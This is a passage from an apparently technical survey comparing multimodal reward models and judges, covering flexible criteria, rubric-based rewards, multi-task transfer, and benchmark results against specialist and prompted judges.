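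Wang and colleagues started from a version of UnifiedReward-Think with a Qwen3-VL backbone and collected 50,000 image pairs and 50,000 video pairs. GPT-5.2 wrote evaluations in this format for 45,000 pairs of each kind, and the model learned to reproduce them. The remaining pairs were for DPO. The model wrote two evaluations of each pair, and DPO trained it on them according to three rules:

- If only one evaluation chose the human-preferred output, that evaluation was the better one.
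- If both did, GPT-5.2 chose the one with better reasoning, and people checked its choice.
- If neither did, the researchers discarded both.

The second rule gives the model something to learn from even when both verdicts are right, which UnifiedReward-Think's GRPO reward can't do.

The table shows accuracy on two tests of generated images and two of generated videos.

| Model | GenAI-Bench images | Multimodal RewardBench 2 images | GenAI-Bench videos | MJ-Bench-Video |
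|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think | 72.3 | 66.0 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex before DPO | 71.5 | 67.5 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| With DPO, but no pairs where both verdicts were right | 72.0 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| Full UnifiedReward-Flex | 73.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 72.0 |

Before DPO, the model was less accurate than UnifiedReward-Think on three of the four tests, although it already chose its own criteria. Adding the pairs where both verdicts were right improved accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, so ranking the reasoning seems to help. Part of this gain could come from the extra training data.

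The comparison with UnifiedReward-Think doesn't show how much flexible criteria help, because the backbones may differ. UnifiedReward-Think's 72.3% on GenAI-Bench images is close to the 72.5% reported earlier for its LLaVA-OneVision version. Its Qwen2.5-VL version scored 76.6% on the same test, higher than UnifiedReward-Flex with the newer Qwen3-VL. A fairer test would be to train the same backbone on the same pairs with a fixed list of criteria.

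One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows a risk in letting the judge choose and weigh the criteria. The prompt describes a woman pouring water from a kettle and specifies that the camera stay still. In one video the camera tilts and pans to follow the kettle, and in the other it stays still but the water looks like gel. On how well each video matched the prompt, UnifiedReward-Flex gave the video with the moving camera 1 point to the other's 9 for camera movement, but 9 to 1 for pouring, 6 to 4 for the woman and the kitchen, and 7 to 3 for anatomy. That video had the higher total, 23 to 17, and the model chose it in this dimension even though it broke the camera instruction. Many people might agree, but a user who needed a still camera would have no separate input for requiring it.

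Writing so many criteria also takes time. When Wang and colleagues trained an image generator, each step took 143 seconds with UnifiedReward-Flex, compared with 124 for UnifiedReward-Think and 109 for UnifiedReward.

### Rubrics written before the comparison

Another approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria, before the judge compares any outputs. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) derives rubrics from a small number of labeled pairs, without training the judge. A vision-language model receives a prompt, two images and the human preference, and writes up to five candidate rubrics explaining why the preferred image is better. A separate step checks whether a judge using each rubric chooses the same image as the human. The method revises rubrics that fail and discards those that keep failing. A language model then merges the remaining rubrics into one for the whole task, such as image generation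 or image editing.

Checking a rubric against a single pair doesn't show whether it captures the real reason for the preference or a coincidence. If people preferred an image for its natural-looking hands, and it also happened to have a blue background, a rubric that rewards blue backgrounds would pass too. Merging rubrics from many pairs may remove such coincidences, because a real reason should recur more often.

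The merged rubric made every tested judge more accurate. The table gives results from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* without and with the rubric.

| Judge | HPDv3 images | Multimodal RewardBench 2 images | Multimodal RewardBench 2 edits | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 → 70.2 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 59.2 → 65.5 | 54.0 → 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 → 76.1 | 70.5 → 74.7 | 73.8 → 77.5 | 57.5 → 61.0 |
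| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 → 78.3 | 75.1 → 78.9 | 77.4 → 79.2 | 61.2 → 63.3 |

The gains range from 1.7 to 6.3 points. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* interprets them as evidence that the judges already had the necessary knowledge but lacked a clear way to apply it. The smallest judge gained the most on both parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2, where it had the most room to improve. GPT-5 gained the most on the other two tests.

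The rubric can also provide a reward for training an image generator. The generator makes two images for a prompt, and a judge uses the rubric to choose the better one. The winner receives a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one, regardless of how close the comparison was. Although the judge uses many criteria, the reward indicates only which image won and doesn't include a score for each criterion.

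The judge in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* uses the same merged rubric for every prompt in a task, although the paper calls its rubrics prompt-specific. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* instead writes new criteria for each prompt. A rubric for the whole task can require correct object counts, while one written for "a red apple beside two green pears" can require one apple and two pears. Writing the more specific rubric requires an extra model call for each new prompt, but the same rubric can be used for all the images made from that prompt.

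The methods differ mainly in where the criteria come from and how often they change.

| Method | Source of the criteria | When they change |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | The user | Whenever the user writes a new one |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | The reward model | With each comparison |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Other models, working from labeled pairs | With each task |
| *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* | Another model, working from the prompt | With each prompt |

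Only Omni-RewardModel-BT was trained to take the user's own criterion as input. The other methods use criteria to predict more accurately what people in general would prefer. A user could add a requirement to a written rubric, but the accuracy gains above don't show how well a judge would follow that requirement.

### Stated criteria and personal taste

Jin et al. and Wang et al. both describe their work as a step towards personalized preferences, but neither model learns what a particular person likes. Omni-RewardModel-BT takes a stated criterion, so two people who write the same criterion get the same scores. UnifiedReward-Flex adapts to the prompt but takes neither a stated criterion nor information about the user, so how it judges two images for a given prompt doesn't depend on who is asking.

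Inferring someone's taste requires evidence about that person. PIGReward, from *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), takes a prompt, two images and a "preference context" for the user, which a companion model can derive from the user's past image choices. It then compares the images on criteria specific to that user. Jin and colleagues also mention PAL, which represents each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared types and can adapt to a new user after a few comparisons.

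Past choices are often ambiguous. Someone who picks three dark images may like dark images in general, or may have been making posters for a horror film. More choices help to distinguish these explanations, but a new user has made few. In presenting *P-GenRM*, a personalized reward model for text, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier systems for generalizing poorly to new users with little feedback, and for reducing preferences that vary with the situation to a small, fixed set of principles.

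Taste also needs a different kind of test, with many choices from each user, some for the model to learn from and others to test it. If three annotators agree that a glass contains beer instead of coffee, their agreement is evidence that the label is right, but they can't determine by vote which of two paintings a fourth person would hang at home, because the correct label is that person's own choice. Omni-RewardBench has no such records of each user's choices, so a high score on it would not show that a model can predict an individual's taste.

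Stated criteria can also conflict with a person's taste. Someone who usually picks dark, moody images may want a bright one for a child's birthday invitation. A judge that relies only on past choices would favour the wrong image. If it uses both past choices and the explicit request, it should give priority to the request.

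## Whether training on many tasks improves each one

Wang and colleagues built UnifiedReward partly on the hypothesis that training on one judging task improves performance on others. Testing this requires training the same backbone on different sets of tasks. When they did so, UnifiedReward beat its single-task versions on all four tasks, and the extra data probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Jin and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, but their Omni-RewardModel-BT only matched its narrower versions on the tasks those versions were trained for, so its main advantage was that it covered more tasks.

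### How one task can help or harm another

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, a study of text-only judges, give a formula for what happens when several tasks share one set of weights. A small training step changes the loss on task e by about

Change in loss = −η × [ λₑ‖gₑ‖² + Σ λ_d⟨gₑ, g_d⟩ ]

Here η is the step size, λ is a task's weight in the training mix, and g is the task's gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest. The sum covers all the other tasks. The product ⟨gₑ, g_d⟩ is positive when the changes that help task d also help task e, and negative when they harm task e.

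Suppose two tasks each have a weight of 0.5 and ‖gₑ‖² is 1. If the product is 0.4, the brackets contain 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so task e improves faster than it would from its own half of the data alone. If the product is −0.4, the brackets contain 0.3 and task e improves more slowly, and if the product is below −1, task e gets worse.

The product can also change during training. Two tasks may at first both teach the model to look closely at pictures and state a clear preference, then conflict once it has learned to do so.

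### UnifiedReward with and without the other tasks

The table shows accuracy for versions of UnifiedReward trained on different data, all built on the 7B LLaVA-OneVision backbone. The tests are VL-RewardBench, ShareGPTVideo, the image part of GenAI-Bench, and VideoGen-RewardBench. The two generation columns exclude ties.

| Training data | Text answers about images | Text answers about videos | Generated images | Generated videos |
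|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 48.2 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| The tested task alone | 47.4 | 74.2 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| The same, with as many updates as the full model | 49.0 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| Plus the other task in the same medium | 50.4 | 78.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 |
| Plus the same kind of task in the other medium | 52.7 | 76.6 | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| All four tasks | 66.1 | 84.0 | 70.9 | 79.3 |

Every added task improved accuracy. For judging text answers about images, accuracy was 47.4% when the model was trained on that task alone, 50.4% with image generation added, 52.7% with video understanding added, and 66.1% with all the tasks.

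It is harder to tell which tasks help each other most. In three of the four columns, adding the same kind of task in the other medium worked better than adding the other task in the same medium. For example, training the model to judge generated images helped it judge generated videos more than training it to judge text about videos did. But the larger of the two added datasets also worked better in three of the four columns, so the pattern may reflect the amount of data instead.

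The final jump for text answers about images is also hard to explain. Adding image generation alone raised the score by 3.0 points, but adding both generation tasks to the two understanding tasks raised it by 13.4. Wang and colleagues don't report results for any set of three tasks, so the cause could be video generation or the full combination.

The overall figures for this test also don't fit the category scores, because no weighting of the three categories yields both 29.6% for the backbone and 47.4% for the single-task model. Macro accuracy doesn't have this problem and shows a similar pattern. It was 46.8% for the single-task model, 53.5% with image generation, 55.1% with video understanding and 66.5% with all the tasks. Two-thirds of the gain from single-task to all-task training came from hallucination questions, where accuracy rose from 38.3% to 78.4%.

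The full model trained on about 236,000 examples, compared with 50,000 for the image-understanding specialist. To control for longer training, Wang and colleagues repeated each specialist's examples until it had made as many updates as the full model. The extra updates added only 0.7 to 1.6 points. They conclude that neither longer training nor more data explains UnifiedReward's lead, but the control tests only longer training, because the image-understanding specialist saw the same 50,000 examples almost five times instead of 236,000 distinct ones.

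### Training on one task and testing on another

Wang and colleagues also tested each single-task model on the other three tasks. They label the last column of these results "GenAI Video", but its figures are the same as the VideoGen-RewardBench results they report elsewhere.

| Trained on | Text answers about images | Text answers about videos | Generated images | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
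| Nothing | 29.6 | 48.2 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| Text answers about images | 47.4 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 52.5 |
| Generated images | 41.0 | 55.8 | 64.0 | 55.2 |
| Text answers about videos | 40.2 | 74.2 | 57.5 | 57.8 |
| Generated videos | 36.0 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 62.4 |

All twelve transfers are positive, ranging from 2.3 to 14.5 points. The most striking result is for generated images, where a model trained only to judge text about images reached 61.8%, close to the 64.0% of the specialist trained on about 69,000 examples of generated images. It therefore achieved about 80% of the specialist's improvement over the backbone without training on any generated images. This fits the idea that checking an answer against a picture takes much the same skill as checking a picture against a caption.

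The same training added only 2.3 points for generated videos, which is unsurprising because still pictures don't show motion. Training on text about videos added 7.6 points.

The first column is weaker evidence because every model in it, including the specialist, did worse than guessing. The untrained backbone got 20.1% of the hallucination questions right. It must often have preferred the hallucinated answer or failed to give a usable verdict, and training on almost any clearly labeled comparisons might reduce both problems. Training the backbone in the same format with random labels would show how much of the gain came from learning to give a usable verdict, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

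### A stricter check with less data

Another of their experiments varies the number of examples from each task. They meant it to study imbalance, but it also controls better for the amount of data.

| Examples of generated videos | Examples of each other task | Generated videos | Text answers about videos | Generated images | Text answers about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 62.1 | 58.1 |
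| 10,000 | 20,000 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 64.9 | 60.2 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 69.8 | 75.9 | 66.0 | 61.5 |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 72.0 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 72.9 | 77.1 | 66.9 | 61.8 |

The joint model in the first row trained on 40,000 examples in total, fewer than any of the specialists. It scored 58.1% on text answers about images, compared with 47.4% for a specialist trained on 50,000 examples of that task alone, so more data can't explain the gain.

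On generated images, however, the same joint model scored 62.1%, below the 64.0% of the specialist with about 69,000 examples. It was also slightly worse on text answers about videos, scoring 73.0% against 74.2% for the specialist. In both cases the specialist had at least five times as many examples of the tested task, so the joint model did well to come so close.

For generated images, the second row is the closest to a fair comparison, because its joint model trained on 70,000 examples in total and the specialist on about 69,000. The joint model scored 64.9% and the specialist 64.0%, so the two were about equal on this task, and the joint model could also judge the other three tasks.

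Joint training helped more with generated videos. The smallest joint model scored 71.5%, above the specialist's 62.4% on VideoGen-RewardBench and 69.4% on GenAI-Bench. The column label could refer to either test, but the joint model's score is higher in both cases.

These comparisons are incomplete because Wang and colleagues don't report results for specialists trained on 10,000 examples. They also don't say how they chose the smaller samples. The image-understanding specialist's data were half pairs and half single scores, while the test uses only pairs. If the 10,000 examples contained a larger share of pairs, that would explain part of the joint model's advantage.

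### When other tasks crowd one out

The first three rows also show a drawback of joint training. When the number of examples for each of the other three tasks rose from 10,000 to 30,000 and generated-video examples stayed at 10,000, accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5% to 69.8%, while the other tasks improved. Adding 20,000 generated-video examples raised accuracy on generated videos to 72.9% without harming the other tasks.

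Wang and colleagues hoped joint training would make up for UnifiedReward's shortage of video pairs, but their results suggest it does so only up to a point. Some training on other tasks helps with judging videos, since even the model in the third row beats the specialist on both tests. But tripling the extra examples did not raise accuracy further, which suggests they had stopped helping.

One explanation is that what the model learns early in training helps all the tasks, but the tasks conflict later. However, the fall is only 1.7 points and each mixture has a single result, so some of it could be due to chance differences between training runs.

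### Omni-Reward: one judge in place of several

Jin and colleagues trained versions of Omni-RewardModel-BT on parts of its data. One was trained only on text answers to text prompts (about 74,000 pairs), another only on text answers about images (161,000), and a third only on generated images and videos (82,000). The table excludes ties, and asterisks mark tasks that no version was trained on.

| Task | Backbone, prompted | Text prompts only | Text about images only | Generation only | All data |
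|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text prompts | 74.0 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 59.8 | 85.8 |
| Text answers about images | 66.1 | 67.2 | 73.7 | 55.4 | 72.8 |
| Text answers about videos* | 71.6 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 59.7 | 79.5 |
| Text answers about audio* | 69.8 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| Generated images | 58.5 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| Generated videos | 61.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 73.6 | 72.8 |
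| Generated audio* | 54.8 | 58.1 | 63.6 | 58.8 | 66.4 |
| Generated 3D objects* | 54.9 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| Edited images* | 48.8 | 59.9 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| Average | 62.2 | 64.2 | 66.4 | 64.6 | 73.7 |

Training only on generation lowered the model's accuracy on text prompts from 74.0% to 59.8%, or from 61.4% to 52.3% with ties included. Training only on text about images lowered its accuracy on generated images from 58.5% to 47.6%. In UnifiedReward's experiments, however, the same kind of training raised accuracy on generated images by 8.6 points.

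The models' designs may explain the disagreement. UnifiedReward keeps its backbone's output layer, whereas Omni-RewardModel-BT has a new reward head. There is no reason to expect a head trained only on written answers to score pictures sensibly. Scores below the prompted backbone's therefore don't prove that training damaged the backbone's existing skills. The starting points also differ, since LLaVA-OneVision was close to chance on generated images and had more room to improve.

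The full mix avoided these losses but added little on the tasks with training data. It scored 67.1% on generated images, compared with 67.8% for the generation-only version. The figures are 58.4% and 58.9% with ties included, a difference of three items out of 509. The full mix was also within a point of the narrow versions on text prompts, text about images and generated videos, although it trained on almost four times as much data as the generation-only version.

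Jin and colleagues emphasize that the model trained on the full mix averages 7.3 points higher than the best narrow version. Much of this lead comes from testing each narrow model on tasks it wasn't built for. If a developer used the version trained on text about images for every text-output task and the generation-only version for every generation task, the pair would average 72.8%, compared with 73.7% for the single model. Nearly all of that difference comes from generated audio. Replacing two models with one at almost no loss is useful, but it isn't evidence that the tasks improve one another.

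Transfer is easier to see within text judging. On plain text prompts, the version trained on text about images scored 85.8%, and the version trained on plain text prompts scored about the same, 85.3%. The first version's larger dataset probably helped. Its 28,000 pairs with written criteria may have helped too, since every item in the benchmark has a written criterion.

### Audio and 3D without training data

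Omni-RewardData contains no audio or 3D examples, yet the full model improved on all three tasks that involve audio or 3D. Jin and colleagues describe this as generalization to unseen modalities, but the three results need different explanations.

For 3D objects, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 77.7%, and almost all of the gain came from the generation data. The benchmark shows each object as a set of rendered views, so the judge receives ordinary images. HPSv2, which was trained only on images, scored 70.5% on the same task. The result shows that image judging extends to pictures of 3D objects, and that a judge could do well without understanding 3D data.

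The judge's accuracy on questions about audio rose from 69.8% to 75.5%, but the version trained on text alone already reached 74.6%. Because the answers are written, better judgment of writing may explain most of the gain. A test with the sound removed would show how often the judge needs the recording.

Generated audio is the strongest case for transfer, because judging it requires comparing the sounds themselves. Accuracy without ties rose from 54.8% to 66.4%, and none of the narrow versions did as well. With ties included, it rose from 21.9% to 64.0%, but very few of these items are real ties. The prompted backbone probably lost most of its points by calling clear differences ties, while the trained model had a tie threshold chosen to suit the benchmark.

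The backbone had learned to process sound before any reward training, and Jin and colleagues froze its audio encoder. Reward training could therefore teach the model how to use a prompt and a criterion without damaging its ability to process sound. The 411 items come from only about 137 pairs of clips, all made by one audio generator, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did include audio in their training data. Their model judges text answers about images, video and audio. They removed parts of the data while keeping a 3B backbone and the training method fixed.

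| Training data | Image test | Video test | Audio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Audio | 52.4 | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| Images and audio | 55.7 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Video and audio | 53.0 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| All three | 58.5 | 67.4 | 65.1 |

Training on the full dataset gave the best result on each test, which Kong and colleagues call clear evidence of transfer. For audio, however, the gain over training on audio alone is only 1.3 points, and the full dataset is also larger, with 41,000 pairs compared with 11,800 in the audio set.

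Training on audio alone raised video accuracy by 7.7 points, and training on all three kinds of data raised it by 9.3, so most of the improvement didn't require training on videos. The model may have learned general skills for comparing written answers, such as following the rubric and noticing missing details. The audio test is also close to a text test, because Kong and colleagues made it by converting prompts from an older text dataset into synthetic speech.

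### Why correlated scores don't prove transfer

Jin and colleagues also compared many models' scores across the nine tasks. Models that judged one understanding task well usually judged the others well too, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 among text, image and video understanding. Correlations among image, video and 3D generation were mostly between 0.7 and 0.8. The researchers interpret this as a sign that judges can generalize among understanding tasks and among generation tasks.

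A strong backbone could produce the same correlations without any transfer. Suppose three prompted judges score 60%, 70% and 80% on text answers about images, and 55%, 65% and 75% on those about videos. The correlation is perfect, but the third model may score highest on both because it is larger or newer. Most of the models in the comparison had no reward training, so their scores can't show what training on one judging task does to another.

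Only an experiment that changes the training data can show whether training on many tasks improves each one. Scores on two tasks can be positively correlated across models even when training on one task harms the other, because another factor can raise both scores.

### More experiments with a fixed backbone

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares single-task and joint training on six image-judging tasks. The researchers used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and tried both next-word training and GRPO. Three tasks cover the naturalness, technical quality and rationality of generated images. Two cover how well an image matches its text (SeeTRUE and ImageReward), and one covers safety (UnsafeBench). The scores are macro-F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases and gives both possible answers equal weight.

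| Task | Next-word, single | Next-word, joint | GRPO, single | GRPO, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 78.6 | 81.8 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Technical quality | 77.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Rationality | 78.1 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| SeeTRUE | 80.4 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| ImageReward | 65.0 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| UnsafeBench | 90.3 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 85.2 |

With next-word training, the joint model scored higher than the single-task models on four tasks and lower on two. The largest gains were on the three quality tasks, which come from the same benchmark and have the smallest training sets. With GRPO, the joint model scored higher on three tasks and lower on three, and the averages were almost identical (79.7 for the joint model and 79.9 for the single-task models). Wu and colleagues say that joint training gives superior results, but their GRPO figures support the weaker claim that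 one model can replace six with little loss in average score.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the joint models could handle a new format. In all the training tasks, the model answered a yes-or-no question about one image, while in the new test it chose between two images. On safety, the untrained backbone scored 73.1, the joint GRPO model 82.2 and the joint next-word model only 49.4. The next-word model still depended on the format that its six training tasks shared. The test didn't include the single-task models, so it shows an advantage of GRPO over next-word training but not of joint training over single-task training.

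Transfer seems to run mainly from text-only judging to multimodal judging. Wang, Huo and colleagues found that MSRL's text stage improved its judgment of answers about images, and the BaseReward experiments also suggest this. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on more than ten preference datasets for those experiments. The model trained on Tulu-3, a text-only set, scored 94.7% on Multimodal RewardBench's safety and bias questions, while the model trained on a multimodal set three times as large scored 38.2%. Tulu-3 contained many safety examples, and what the model learned from them carried over to questions with pictures.

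However, a model needs training on images to learn to check an answer against an image. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions, training on the text-only datasets gave scores between 57.6% and 62.6%, while training on either of two multimodal datasets gave over 90%.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding three multimodal datasets to four text datasets did not improve a model's results on text-only tests. Ordinary language models trained on the same text did better than that model, with or without the multimodal data. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate reward model for text, with the system choosing between it and the multimodal model according to the input.

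### Training the specialists first

Su and colleagues found similar conflicts between mathematics, code and safety in text-only judges. Training a 7B judge on mathematics with GRPO raised its accuracy on RewardBench's code questions from 86.8% to 91.6%, but lowered it on safety questions from 71.9% to 68.9%. Adding code and then safety data raised safety accuracy to 82.2%, while mathematics accuracy fell from 96.4% to 92.6%.

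Their formula allows for this mix of help and harm. Checking a proof and checking a program both require following a chain of steps, but recognizing a harmful request takes a different skill. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) reports a related conflict in models that generate images themselves, where understanding and generation interfere with each other more when they share more parameters.

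RM-OPD tries to avoid the conflict by training a specialist for each domain and then combining them. The combined model, or student, writes its own judgment of a pair, and the specialist for that domain evaluates every token of it:

Signal for a token = log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.5, the signal is +0.92 and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist instead gives it 0.05, the signal is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. Unlike GRPO's single reward for the whole output, this signal can correct a bad reasoning step even when the verdict is right.

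RM-OPD also reweights tokens to give each domain its intended share of influence. Judgments of mathematics are long and accounted for 63% of the tokens the student wrote, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. If the intended shares are equal, a mathematics token counts about half as much as average and a safety token more than twice as much. Without reweighting, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and barely changed on mathematics. UnifiedReward's results for generated videos suggest that the same problem can affect visual tasks.

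Su and colleagues compared RM-OPD with GRPO on the mixed data, using two backbones. The specialist figures average the results of each specialist in its own domain.

| Backbone and test | Untrained | Specialists | Mixed GRPO | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RM-Bench | 72.5 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, JudgeBench | 58.6 | 75.4 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
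| Qwen2.5-7B, RM-Bench | 65.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, JudgeBench | 57.9 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.3 |

The mixed model trailed the specialists every time, and on the last test it was no better than the untrained backbone. RM-OPD closed most or all of the gap. Across twelve test sets with the DeepSeek backbone, it averaged 79.5%, compared with 79.1% for the specialists, which remained slightly better at mathematics and code.

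The gains outside the three domains were less consistent. On one test of ordinary chat, RM-OPD scored 61.0%, compared with 58.1% for the mixed model. But it scored lower than the mixed model when judging pairs of creative writing, at 65.0% compared with 67.7%.

With RM-OPD, a developer runs only one judge but has to train three specialists and then a fourth model, which defeats the unified model's purpose of reducing training. RM-OPD also hasn't been tested on images, video or audio. A multimodal version could use one specialist for written answers and another for generated images, the two kinds of judging that conflicted most in Omni-Reward's experiments.

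## Comparison with specialists and prompted judges

A developer who needs a judge can use a unified model, a specialist for each task, or a general-purpose model prompted to compare outputs. On older tests, UnifiedReward beat the specialists of its time and a prompted GPT-4o. On a harder test from December 2025, it only matched the best image specialist, and larger prompted models beat both. Trained judges have since closed much of the gap with prompted models, though often by specializing again.

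### UnifiedReward's results on older tests

Wang and colleagues compared UnifiedReward with seven earlier reward models for generated images and videos. The table gives accuracy with ties dropped. GPT-4o's scores come from the MSRL paper by Wang, Huo and colleagues.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench images | GenAI-Bench videos | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.0 | – | – |
| PickScore | 67.2 | – | – |
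| HPSv2 | 68.4 | – | – |
| LiFT | – | 60.1 | 58.3 |
| VideoScore | – | 70.6 | 49.9 |
| VideoReward | – | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| VisionReward | 66.4 | 73.1 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 59.6 | 63.5 | 62.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |

On images, UnifiedReward leads HPSv2 by a modest 2.5 points. With ties counted, PickScore is the closest rival, at 53.2% to UnifiedReward's 54.8%. UnifiedReward's lead on videos is larger, and the VideoGen-RewardBench result is the more impressive because the developers of VideoReward, a competing judge, built that benchmark.

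UnifiedReward won these comparisons only with joint training. Its image-only version scored 64.0%, below all four image specialists, and its video-only version scored 69.4% on GenAI-Bench's videos, below VideoReward. A large vision-language backbone was therefore not enough to beat a small CLIP scorer such as HPSv2, which was trained on more than ten times as many image examples.

### How much the backbone contributes

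UnifiedReward's Qwen2.5-VL versions come in three sizes, and the largest is the most accurate.

| Backbone | GenAI-Bench images | GenAI-Bench videos | VL-RewardBench, macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 70.9 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 68.9 | 78.5 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.0 | 82.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 79.0 | 85.9 | 79.3 |

At 7 billion parameters, the gain from the newer backbone on generated images is about twice UnifiedReward's lead over HPSv2. A comparison between two reward models can therefore reflect their backbones more than their training methods.

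The even larger rise in overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench, from 66.1% to 77.7%, is unreliable. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists 181 general questions in the test, 749 on hallucination and 317 on reasoning. Weighting UnifiedReward's category scores by those numbers gives 71.3% for LLaVA-OneVision and 72.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, a gain of less than one point. The printed totals would roughly match the category scores if general questions made up half of the test instead of 15%.

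The macro averages match the category scores. They rose by 8.9 points because the Qwen version's gains of 23.6 points on general questions and 13.1 on reasoning outweighed its drop on hallucination, even though hallucination is by far the largest category. The newer backbone therefore makes a better judge for developers who care more about catching mistakes on general questions and reasoning than about catching hallucinations.

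Li and colleagues show how much a backbone can contribute with almost no training. They froze Qwen3-VL and trained only a linear head, which scores an answer by taking a weighted sum of the model's average internal features for that answer. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the head has 2,048 weights. Each training pair consists of a caption from the web and a damaged copy, in which a red fence might become blue. The head learns to score the original higher, without any human preference data.

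This head reached 66.9% overall on VL-RewardBench with the 2B backbone and 72.4% with the 32B one, compared with GPT-4o's 65.8%. But nearly all of its strength was in hallucination and reasoning. On general questions it scored between 42% and 48%, worse than guessing. It is therefore good at catching factual errors but can't replace a general judge.

### A harder test: Multimodal RewardBench 2

Most of these tests use outputs from older models. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, collected outputs from 23 newer models and agents, including GPT-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They released the benchmark in December 2025 and published it at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks:

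- images generated from text
- edited images
- interleaved outputs, such as illustrated how-to guides
- answers to reasoning problems, some of which include sketches

For the first three tasks, nine general-purpose models judged each candidate pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts. Hu and colleagues discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 of 18) agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the outputs in each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers removed pairs with widely differing ratings, no clear preference or a tied vote, and kept about half.

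Hu and colleagues contrast human performance of over 90% with the judges' lower scores, but they had already removed many pairs on which people disagreed. Annotators agreed on 95.6% of the remaining pairs. People would agree less often on unfiltered pairs.

Annotators checked individual answers for the reasoning task, which has no nine-judge filter. In each pair, the preferred answer has a correct result and reasoning that all three annotators accepted. The rejected answer has either a wrong result or a correct result with seriously flawed reasoning.

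In the final test, each judge also sees every pair in both orders, and each verdict counts separately. The editing column below covers only edits of a single image, and the reasoning column covers only answers without images, because EditReward and UnifiedReward were trained for those cases.

| Judge | Type | Generated images | Edited images | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Specialist | 54.0 | – | – |
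| HPSv2 | Specialist | 54.7 | – | – |
| PickScore | Specialist | 58.6 | – | – |
| HPSv3 | Specialist | 60.2 | – | – |
| EditReward | Specialist | – | 67.2 | – |
| UnifiedReward | Unified | 59.8 | – | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Prompted | 50.4 | 57.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompted | 64.1 | 66.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 70.5 | 74.3 | 83.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro did better still on generated images, at 74.4%. On the full editing and reasoning tasks it scored 74.9% and 79.5%.

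UnifiedReward is effectively tied with the specialist HPSv3 on generated images, even though it also covers other tasks. The difference is 0.4 points, or four pairs in a thousand. Hu and colleagues list both models as fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL as HPSv3's backbone, so the two backbones may differ.

UnifiedReward scored 1.4 points higher than its untrained backbone on reasoning. This part of the test has 350 pairs, so the gain is about five pairs and could easily be chance. EditReward scored 9.4 points higher than the same backbone on edited images and roughly matched Qwen3-VL-32B, a prompted model more than four times its size.

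UnifiedReward also gained 9.4 points over its backbone on generated images, which Hu and colleagues credit to preference training. But VQAScore reached 58.3%, only 1.5 points away from UnifiedReward, with the same backbone and no preference training. VQAScore computes a score for each image from the probabilities the backbone assigns to possible answers, instead of prompting the backbone to write a comparison. Much of UnifiedReward's gain may therefore come from better use of information already in the backbone.

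### Why prompted models pulled ahead

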